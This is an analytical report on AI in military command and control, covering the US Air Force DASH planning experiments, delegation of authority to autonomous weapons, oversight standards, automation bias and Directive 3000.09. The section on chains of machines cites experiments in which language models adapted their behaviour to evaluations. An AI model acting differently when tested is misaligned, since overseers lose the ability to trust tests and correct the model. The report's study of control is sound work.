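Ukrainian soldiers have complained of disputes over who made a hit and of attacks on vehicles that were already out of action. Such attacks can earn points but achieve little. The points system also rewards units less for deterring assaults with drones or guarding a quiet sector, because these are harder to record on camera than a burning tank. The government can add rewards for work such as reconnaissance, but then it has to verify that work too.

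Points also favour units with plenty of targets. If two units are equally skilled but one faces four times as many targets, that unit would earn about four times as many points and could buy four times as much equipment. If the enemy then attacked the quieter sector, the unit there would be short of drones. A market like this needs a commander who can overrule it and send equipment to units that have not earned the points for it.

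People could control a swarm in a similar way. CNAS suggests that they might change the swarm's goals or preferences, for example by making targets attractive and threats repellent, and let the vehicles work out their own actions. A badly chosen reward could do more harm in a swarm than in a human unit. A drone crew can see that a tank is a wreck and save its ammunition, but an autonomous weapon might attack the wreck repeatedly if its software counted every hit as a success.

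### The DASH experiments

A headquarters may keep the right to decide but use AI to prepare its decisions. The most detailed public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, software teams build tools for a small part of the job of battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks. Crews then solve simulated problems with and without the tools. Many of the published figures come from Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, so they are the organisers' own results, not an independent evaluation.

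The first experiment took place in the spring of 2025. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes a project leader as saying that machine support could make decisions much faster and better. The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed without extra mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

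In DASH 2, that summer, six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon against an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Overall, the tools were about as accurate as the human crews. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

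Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team, gave a more cautious account. Crews produced three courses of action, or outline plans, in about 16 minutes. The software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of its plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude attributed such errors partly to the two-week deadline. They are hard to catch because the plan looks sensible to anyone who does not know both the weapon and the weather.

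Checking the software's plans would sharply reduce its speed advantage. The crews took 320 seconds per plan and the software took 0.8 seconds, a 400-fold difference. If a person spent two minutes checking each of the software's plans, and the crews' plans needed no check, the software would be less than three times as fast. Repairing or discarding faulty plans would reduce the advantage further.

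DASH 3, in September 2025, covered whole courses of action. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain dealt with problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The figure for the best tool was 97 per cent, and the software worked up to 90 per cent faster than the people.

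The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the conditions favoured software. Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, described these conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, much of which the people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had converted the whole briefing into a form its software could use. A real headquarters would have to do the same with information that is incomplete and changes by the hour. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

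The 97 per cent figure also does not show whether the problem from DASH 2 was solved. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. A tool could therefore score well even if it could not match sensors to cloud conditions.

Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that forces can carry out. Suppose software performed all 13 steps and got each one right 97 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent and nobody caught them, about 67 per cent of the finished plans would be free of error.

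In May 2026 the Air Force began to connect the steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an experiment called MASH that combined three functions: recommending possible actions against a target, choosing the means, and adding the supporting forces. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between tools from different companies. One captain said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the team could now complete five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from the week of practice rather than the software. The data was still being analyzed when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, in which Ohlund spoke only of "initial trends".

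*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further round in September, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Changing the rules is a useful test because a plan can become unlawful or politically unacceptable halfway through. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports that operators and scientists were positive about the results but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026) describes the fifth exercise of a similar Marine Corps project, held at five sites in March.

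### AI agents and the military staff

In the DASH experiments, people kept the right to choose. Ohlund compares a battle manager to a staff officer who prepares a menu of options for a general. But whoever prepares the menu limits the choice. UNIDIR notes that in human staffs, an analyst who nominates one target and disregards others affects what the commander will consider. If software produces 300 options and shows a commander three, its criteria for discarding the other 297 may matter more than the final choice. To investigate a bad decision properly, a headquarters would need a record of the rejected options.

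The Pentagon announced a larger step in June 2026. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told of plans already under way for an "interoperable network of AI agents", programs that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, NDTV reported. The planned tools cover battle management, decision support and targeting, and Stanley said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. His statement does not specify which decisions one agent may make for another. If one agent ranks targets, another assigns aircraft and a third sets the timing, a commander could approve the result without seeing the choices behind it.

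The revised American targeting doctrine acknowledges part of this danger. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use. But it also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, which would leave less time for oversight. Some targeting experts hope that automation can provide a check. For example, software might compare a proposed target with public maps and alert a person if the building is marked as a school.

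CSIS has proposed replacing the traditional staff, which has separate sections for intelligence, operations, supply and other functions, with smaller teams that work with AI agents. A smaller headquarters would be easier to move and hide. The DASH results support a more modest change, in which software drafts options and specialists still judge them. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. A headquarters that dismissed its specialists would lose that expertise. It might also have trouble replacing them, because junior officers learn to recognise a bad plan partly by making plans themselves.

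Outsiders know much less about Chinese headquarters. Simonetti and Tripodi wrote in 2020 that China aimed to use AI to exploit large amounts of intelligence, produce a common picture of operations and speed up battlefield decisions. In 2021, CNAS described Chinese command as highly centralised and directive, and suggested that American forces might cope better with a degraded network. Both sources predate the recent advances in AI, and neither shows how well Chinese tools work or how much authority commanders give them. AI could strengthen central control by giving Beijing a clearer view of each theatre. It could equally help Chinese units operate without contact with Beijing, in which case an American plan to paralyse them by jamming would fail.

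## Delegating authority to machines

After a headquarters chooses a course of action, someone has to turn it into instructions that a weapon can carry out. An autonomous weapon receives delegated authority, which is permission to use force within stated limits on area, time, target type and expected harm.

### From a political aim to a weapon's settings

Suppose an army has invaded a country. The government wants to stop it without drawing a neutral neighbour into the war, and the country's reserves need ten days to reach the front. The table shows how the government's decision passes down to a group of drones.

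| Level | Decision | What a rule can state | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Stop the invasion and keep the neighbour out of the war | No attacks across the neighbour's border | How much risk of a border incident to accept |
| Campaign plan | Cut the invader's fuel supply until the reserves arrive | Dates and roads | Whether fuel is still the invader's weak point |
| Rules of engagement | Attack military supply vehicles, stay 10 km from the border and ask before striking in a town | Distances and a list of towns | Whether a hired civilian lorry counts as military |
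| Mission order | Halve fuel deliveries on two main roads | The roads and the number of deliveries | Which attacks matter most and when to stop early |
| Drone settings | Search a strip along each road for six hours, and attack tankers if expected civilian harm is below a set figure | All four limits | Whether an attack is still worth its cost |

Each step makes the order more exact but drops part of the reason for it. The drones' settings contain nothing about the reserves. If the reserves arrived early or the invaders began to withdraw, a lieutenant who knew the purpose of the order would ask whether burning one more tanker was worth the danger to people nearby. The drones would attack the tanker anyway, because all four limits still held.

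Limits on place and time are the easiest to write because a weapon can measure both while its navigation works. Limits on target type depend on recognition software that sometimes makes mistakes. Limits on expected harm are the hardest to write because, although software might estimate how many civilians an attack would hurt, the acceptable number depends on what the attack would achieve, which changes during a campaign.

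The commander could add exceptions, such as an order to stop when the reserves arrive, but the list would never be complete. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper with civilian examples, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. A convoy's slow speed, for instance, might point to a heavy load of fuel or to a column of refugees. They suggest that before an AI agent acts, people specify its purposes, its boundaries, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must ask a person. Of these, the drones in the example have only boundaries.

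Acceptable actions can also add up to an unacceptable result. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week turns away mostly students who need supervision. Similarly, if each attack may cause at most 0.1 expected civilian deaths, 5,000 attacks could kill 500 civilians without any attack breaking the limit. A government that would not accept this needs a limit for the whole campaign. If that limit is 50 deaths and 100 groups of drones share it equally, each group can make five attacks at the maximum level of harm. A group on a busy road might use up its share in an hour, and it could use another group's unused share only if the two could communicate.

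Two American weapons show why the size of the search area matters. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions that find armoured vehicles by themselves within an area of up to 15 acres. The LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to find hidden missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, about 2,600 times as much. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, reports that the LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

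The area a weapon must search grows with time because its target can move. If a ship can travel 50 km in an hour, after one hour it could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. After two hours the circle is four times as large, and the weapon is likely to encounter more ships that it should not attack.

### Mission command

Armies already use mission command to deal with orders that events have made obsolete. Commanders give subordinates a purpose and let them choose the method. The idea goes back to the Prussian army, where General Helmuth von Moltke expected officers to act as their commander would want even when the commander had no time to tell them. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. Disciplined initiative means following orders until they no longer fit the situation, and then acting to achieve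 the commander's intent.

*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) recommends mission command for autonomous weapons. Michael, a US Air Force major studying at an Army staff college, based his argument on imagined futures rather than trials. He went through the US Army's seven principles of mission command: competent subordinates, mutual trust, a shared understanding of the situation, a clear intent, orders that leave the method open, initiative within limits and a willingness to accept risk.

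Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", went further. They revised Robert Bunker's 2020 ratings of six of these principles. Bunker thought machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and he answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues changed those four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They drew on earlier research, recent advances in AI and a fictional story in which an unarmed robot vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The story illustrates their idea but cannot test it, because its writers decided how the vehicle would behave.

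### Do the premises hold for machines?

Shared understanding is the premise with the least evidence. A commander can check that a lieutenant has understood an order by asking what he would do if a bridge were down. The vehicle in the story repeats its mission, route and main constraints, which shows only that it has received the order. Hepworth and colleagues consider a working model of the mission sufficient, but they admit that nobody has defined or measured a machine's understanding. Existing studies measure only how well people understand machines.

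Engineers can partly make up for this by running one order through thousands of simulated situations, which no lieutenant would have time to do. The results are good evidence about situations like the simulated ones, but an enemy will look for situations the engineers missed. Michael expects weapons on a "long tether", with little human oversight, to carry their orders, the commander's intent and the laws of war in their programming. He concedes that some guidance is hard to program, and in those cases he prefers a "short tether", with a person working closely with the weapon.

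Mutual trust means that the commander relies on the subordinate's competence, and the subordinate trusts the commander to support decisions made in good faith. A machine cannot trust anyone, but this may matter less than it seems because a machine does not fear punishment. Without their commander's support, that fear would make officers too cautious.

The commander's reliance on the machine is a more practical problem. Michael cites a survey in which American troops who direct air strikes saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more drone experience were more likely to prefer drones. A software update may change the behaviour of every drone in a fleet overnight, so past experience becomes a poorer guide and the commander also has to trust the designers.

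The evacuation story illustrates disciplined initiative. The commander tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves it later. This is probably right for an ambulance, because the soldier needs surgery and a mistake would delay it by a few minutes. But an armed vehicle that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact might enter a forbidden area or attack a forbidden type of target, which later approval could not undo.

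Orders to weapons therefore have to separate preferences from prohibitions. A machine might trade speed against concealment, but it should not relax a ban on crossing a border, even if crossing would help the mission. A commander could also give a weapon wide freedom to do less than its orders allow, such as by holding back when a scene looks unfamiliar. The enemy could exploit this caution by making military vehicles look like ambulances, so commanders would have to accept some missed targets. Michael expects the danger to soldiers to fall as machines replace them. The main risks in deciding how much initiative to allow would then be escalation, civilian harm and mission failure.

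Acceptance of responsibility is the premise that fails most clearly. American doctrine lists acceptance of risk instead, and Hepworth and colleagues say machines are well suited to this because they can calculate risks, but calculating a risk is different from accepting it. In the story, the vehicle presents three routes with their dangers, and the commander chooses one and is responsible for the choice. CNAS states that people cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.

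When a lieutenant misuses delegated authority, both he and his commander may have to answer for it. If a machine replaces the lieutenant, only the commander is left to answer. Hepworth and colleagues base accountability on the shared rules and checks of the whole military unit, which could leave it unclear who has to explain a particular attack. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever delegates a task must explain and justify the instructions, even if the harm was not their fault. Blame is a separate question, and the law has its own tests of liability.

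An autonomous weapon cannot judge the purpose of an order or answer for the result, so a commander has to set tighter limits for it than a good lieutenant would need. This reverses the usual practice of mission command, in which commanders say as little as possible about method.

### Chains of machines

Commanders can give human officers short orders because officers learn much of what they need through training and shared service. Baum and colleagues point out that AI agents lack this background, and that talking to an agent may not correct its later behaviour as it would a person's. The commander therefore has to state in advance many things that a human subordinate would already know.

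Machines have advantages too, since ten thousand drones can receive exactly the same order and do not tire or seek promotion. But their behaviour may drift from their instructions, and tests do not always reveal this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites experiments in which language models adapted their behaviour to evaluations. Militaries are more likely to use such models to plan operations than to steer small drones, but a planning agent could assign tasks to many drones at once.

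Hepworth and colleagues would allow a machine to split its mission into parts and assign them to other machines. For example, a planning program told to slow fuel deliveries might tell a second program to stop tankers on two roads, and the second program might tell drones to attack large vehicles there. The drones could then attack a bus, although nobody ordered attacks on buses. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such small mismatches can spread down a chain if each agent passes on any request that does not break a fixed rule. If each handover preserved an order's meaning 98 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, about 90 per cent of orders would survive five handovers, and about 480 out of 5,000 would reach the weapons altered.

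Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions needed for that part. An agent with authority over two roads could give a subordinate authority over one of them but could not add a third. Software can check this rule reliably for places, times and target types, so a misunderstanding could still lead to a bad attack within the original limits but could not extend those limits.

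Limits on quantity need an extra check. If a program may order ten attacks and permits each of five subordinates to make ten, no subordinate has more authority than the program, but together they could make 50 attacks. The program has to divide the ten among them, and it must not issue the same permission again when a subordinate fails to report.

Long chains also make it harder to establish who is accountable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest points in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask a person for new authority. A company could set aside money to cover an agent's liability, but a weapon cannot be liable. A military chain could therefore use only the second option, and every halt would add to the queue of requests for human approval. They also want each agent to sign a report on the agents below it, so that investigators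 can trace who delegated what to whom. In war, some of these reports might be lost when the drones carrying them are destroyed. Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework for civilian AI systems and have not tried it on weapons.

### What air defence has shown

For decades, armed forces have delegated authority to air defence systems in advance. Operators may have only seconds to decide how to respond to a missile, and a large raid can overwhelm them. The US Navy's Aegis system, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and the Army's Patriot missile system have therefore had automatic modes since the 1980s, with a human on the loop. CNAS notes that operators can quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

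On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the launch, so Aegis did not fire automatically.

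CNAS blames cognitive overload among the commanders and suggests that better automatic data processing might have prevented the attack. However, the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. A clearer display of the data might have helped.

The captain's authority came from rules of engagement that the United States had revised after an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate Stark killed 37 sailors in 1987. The new rules stressed that captains could fire first if an aircraft showed hostile intent. Judging an aircraft's intent is hard, and a crew under stress got it wrong, so human approval did not make this broad permission safe. An automatic system would have spared Flight 655 if its rule had been to fire only at descending aircraft, but not if its rule had been to fire at every unidentified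 aircraft within a certain distance.

The Patriot cases happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of the threat expected from Iraq. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed.

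On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reportedly tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Its launchers were on standby until the crew received an order to make them ready. This was not an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once. Automatic mode and ready launchers had each seemed safe, but together they allowed the system to attack.

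The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared about 41,000 coalition flights with only nine ballistic missile attacks. If a system mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so 82 per cent of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft. The same error rate would matter much less in a war with thousands of enemy missiles and few friendly flights. Patriot's automatic methods suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the system operated among many friendly aircraft. The deaths are an exception to CNAS's claim that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades.

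A narrower permission could have taken effect only after a warning of a missile raid and ended with the alert. It would have lowered the risk to aircraft between raids but slowed the response if the warning came late.

### When communications fail

A weapon that has lost contact usually cannot determine whether the cause is jamming, a hill or the destruction of its headquarters. The commander can no longer send it instructions, so someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

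A weapon that loses contact with its commanders can hold fire and wait. This prevents attacks based on outdated orders, but the enemy can then stop a whole force by jamming it. Drones that wait in the air also run out of fuel, and troops who rely on them lose their protection.

Returning to base saves the weapon for another mission, but it leaves the area undefended and uses fuel that the weapon could have spent searching. Hundreds of drones returning without working radios could also trigger their own side's air defences. One-way weapons have to come down somewhere or destroy themselves, so they are lost either way.

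Jamming achieves much less if weapons continue the mission after losing their link. Hepworth and colleagues see this resilience as a major advantage of command over continuous control. But the weapons also continue if the government has changed its aims, friendly troops have moved into the area, or a ceasefire has begun. The version of the American directive that CNAS describes requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input, and it cannot ask without a link.

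Authority that expires lets weapons continue for a limited time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend something similar for civilian agents in high-stakes work, whose permissions would last only as long as the task. For weapons, headquarters could renew a permission at regular intervals while the link works. If the permission is to outlast a period of jamming, it has to meet this condition:

length of permission ≥ length of jamming + time between renewals

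The interval between renewals matters because the link may fail just before the next one is due. With hourly renewals, a force needs permissions that last at least six hours to keep fighting through five hours of jamming. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles that find 5,000 possible targets an hour, the weapons could then find 25,000 to 30,000 possible targets after losing contact. One-hour permissions, renewed every ten minutes, would reduce that number to about 4,200 to 5,000, but an hour of jamming would stop the force from fighting.

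If the enemy can jam communications for 12 hours and the government will accept at most 6 hours of attacks without contact, no time limit can meet both constraints. The government has to accept a longer period without contact, let the weapons stop before the jamming ends, or find a communications link that is harder to jam. It can make this choice less severe by setting different rules for different weapons. Defences against incoming missiles might continue for longer, provided that friendly aircraft stay out of the area, while drones that search for vehicles near towns stop early. Commanders can also stagger the expiry times so that the enemy cannot wait for all the weapons to stop at once.

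How long the permission lasts also depends on what the government fears most. If it expects an enemy to destroy its headquarters in a first strike, it will want weapons that can fight for days without contact with commanders. If it is more worried that a border clash could grow into a war, it will want permissions that expire within minutes. Engineers can build either, but political leaders should choose between these risks.

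## Human oversight and legal responsibility

When a drone keeps attacking after it loses contact, nobody is monitoring it. Some governments would accept this if a commander had set careful limits before launch, while others would call it a loss of human control. They disagree because they use different standards of oversight, and the choice of standard also affects who is responsible for an unlawful attack.

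### Four standards of oversight

Formally, the strictest standard requires a person to approve every attack. That person accepts or rejects each target, and a log can record who approved what.

States have not agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the diplomatic debate in 2013. Most proposed definitions require the people who use a weapon to understand what it will do, to know the circumstances in which it will operate, and to be able to limit it or step in. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the facts that people would consider morally relevant, such as the arrival of civilians. "Tracing" requires that investigators be able to trace the result to at least one person who understood the system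 and their own responsibility for it.

The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon, by circumstance and even by function within a single weapon. People must exercise judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that described the vagueness as deliberate.

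Hepworth and colleagues proposed meaningful human command as an alternative. It extends mission command to machines and bases accountability on the whole unit's rules and checks.

### One operation judged four ways

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 one-way drones in a day to destroy an invader's fuel tankers. The scale is realistic because American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian article from Antena 3 based on the Guardian's reporting.

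The commander allows every drone to attack only military tankers, on certain roads, for six hours. In towns, reviewers approve 200 attacks one by one. On open roads, supervisors watch another 500 and can stop them. Jamming cuts off the last 300 drones, which go on attacking until their permissions expire. Three hours after launch, refugees in lorries and buses turn onto one of the roads, and headquarters cannot send this information to the drones that are cut off.

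| Standard | 200 attacks approved one by one | 500 attacks under supervision | 300 attacks out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Meaningful human control | Acceptable if reviewers have enough time and information | Acceptable if supervisors can step in fast enough | Disputed, and hard to defend once the refugees arrive |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if the commander had good reason to allow six hours without contact |
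| Meaningful human command | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable only if the drones can apply the commander's purpose to new events |

Requiring human approval of every attack is the clearest standard, but it does not distinguish attacks overseen by a careful supervisor from attacks made after the radio link was lost. All 200 attacks in the towns would also meet this standard, even if each reviewer looked at the screen for three seconds.

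Supporters of meaningful human control would disagree about the 300 drones. Some accept limits on where and when the drones operate as a form of control, provided that the commander knows what is on the roads. Others insist that someone must be able to intervene. The refugees make the first position much weaker, because the commander's knowledge is out of date and the drones cannot respond to the refugees' presence.

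The American phrase sets no minimum for each attack, so one judgment before launch could cover all 1,000. An investigator would ask whether the commander foresaw the jamming, knew that civilians might use the road, and still had good reason to allow six hours. This is a serious test if someone applies it honestly. But the phrase sets no numerical limit, so the commander could not learn from it beforehand that six hours was too long.

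Under the standard of meaningful human command, the 300 attacks would be acceptable if machines could understand intent. There is little evidence that a drone would hold fire when the buses appeared, so in this case the standard allows more than the machines' abilities justify.

### Automation bias

Because of automation bias, even the 200 approved attacks may involve less human judgment than a reader of the log would assume. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the computer did not report it.

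In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors. Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with instruments alone. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments were correct and they knew the instruments were reliable.

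In a more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its mark. Participants judged whether it was an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, which was in fact random, and then made a final choice. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

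These experiments used simplified tasks and participants who were not trained targeting staff. Real targeting software should also do better than chance, so following it could improve a reviewer's average accuracy. The danger comes mainly from the software's errors, which human approval is supposed to catch. If the software proposes 10 wrong targets among the 200 in the towns, and reviewers follow bad advice as often as Skitka's students did, six or seven of those attacks will go ahead.

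Knowledge of AI seems to affect how much people trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more trusting of AI without making them better at finding errors.

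Having reviewers write down their own opinion before they see the software's would not be enough either, because Holbrook's participants did so and still changed their minds. A headquarters could mix targets it knows to be wrong into the stream of requests, with the weapons disconnected from those cases, and count how many its reviewers reject. This would measure the error rate of human approval, which none of the four standards requires a headquarters to do.

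### How Directive 3000.09 works

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology site, called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often claimed that it does.

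The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its autonomous category includes operator-supervised systems, which an operator can stop before they cause unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. That term expressly excludes a general class of target or a model of tank. An order to attack "that convoy" could therefore fit the semi-autonomous category, but an order to attack "tankers on this road" could not.

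An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

At the first review, reviewers check that the weapon system's design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that a preliminary legal review is complete. By the second review, tests must have shown that trained people can use the system with appropriate judgment and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

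Four kinds of use are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles, when time is short or the attack is very large;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

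Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The Patriot deaths of 2003 show that the exempt defensive uses can be dangerous. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be finished within 10 days of the necessary information arriving. Many of these weapons probably fall under the exemptions for defence, which leave legal review as one of the few checks on them.

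The directive requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For example, a field order to let a drone that entered service as semi-autonomous choose its own targets would require senior review. The directive also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

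In "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, under a law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, and may have a classified annex. The secretary must also report changes to the directive within 30 days and send a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

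These notices inform Congress but do not give it a veto. A force that made 1,000 attacks a day under a waiver could make 30,000 before the notice was due. The committees could then hold hearings or cut funds, which might affect the next campaign more than the current one.

### When the weapon is a network

The directive requires officials to review weapons, but a large force may divide the work of one weapon among many systems. Suppose an unarmed drone finds a lorry, a planning program ranks it as a target, and a missile flies to whatever target the program assigns. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, and it exempts semi-autonomous missiles from senior review. Officials who looked at each part separately might decide that none needed approval, even though the three together choose and attack a target without human involvement.

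On a closer reading, however, the drone, the program and the missile form a single autonomous weapon system, which needs approval. The missile is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its target, and here a program did. The directive relies on the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes weapons and the related equipment they need to function. This is the better interpretation, because otherwise a designer could avoid review by splitting a weapon into parts. CSIS's proposal to name orchestration software in the directive's definition would remove the doubt.

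The procedure would still be hard to apply to a network. Services and agencies submit the weapons they develop. If the Navy bought the drone, the Army bought the missile and a central office supplied the program, the directive does not clearly specify which of them should submit the combination. A commander with 20 types of sensor, five planning programs and ten types of weapon could also assemble 1,000 different chains, too many for three senior officials to examine twice each.

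Reviewers could instead approve conditions for joining the network. One condition could be that no program may assign a target to a weapon unless a person has selected the target or the whole chain has passed review. An article in Just Security urged the Pentagon to clarify how its categories apply when weapons become part of a network of connected platforms.

### The presidential memorandum and the targeting doctrine

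The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update or what it would change. Just Security described it as pending on 24 July. The 2023 text is therefore the most reliable public guide to the rules, although a newer one may have replaced it.

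The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system when needed. By that definition, nobody could control the 300 jammed drones in the example while they were out of contact. The Pentagon could reply that the requirement applies to a system's design and that an enemy caused the loss of control. If the updated directive does not address this case, officials will have to decide it weapon by weapon.

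Under the memorandum's section on accountability, commanders at every level remain responsible for meeting "these obligations", but the obligations listed there concern only censorship, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment, so it neither guarantees nor removes that standard.

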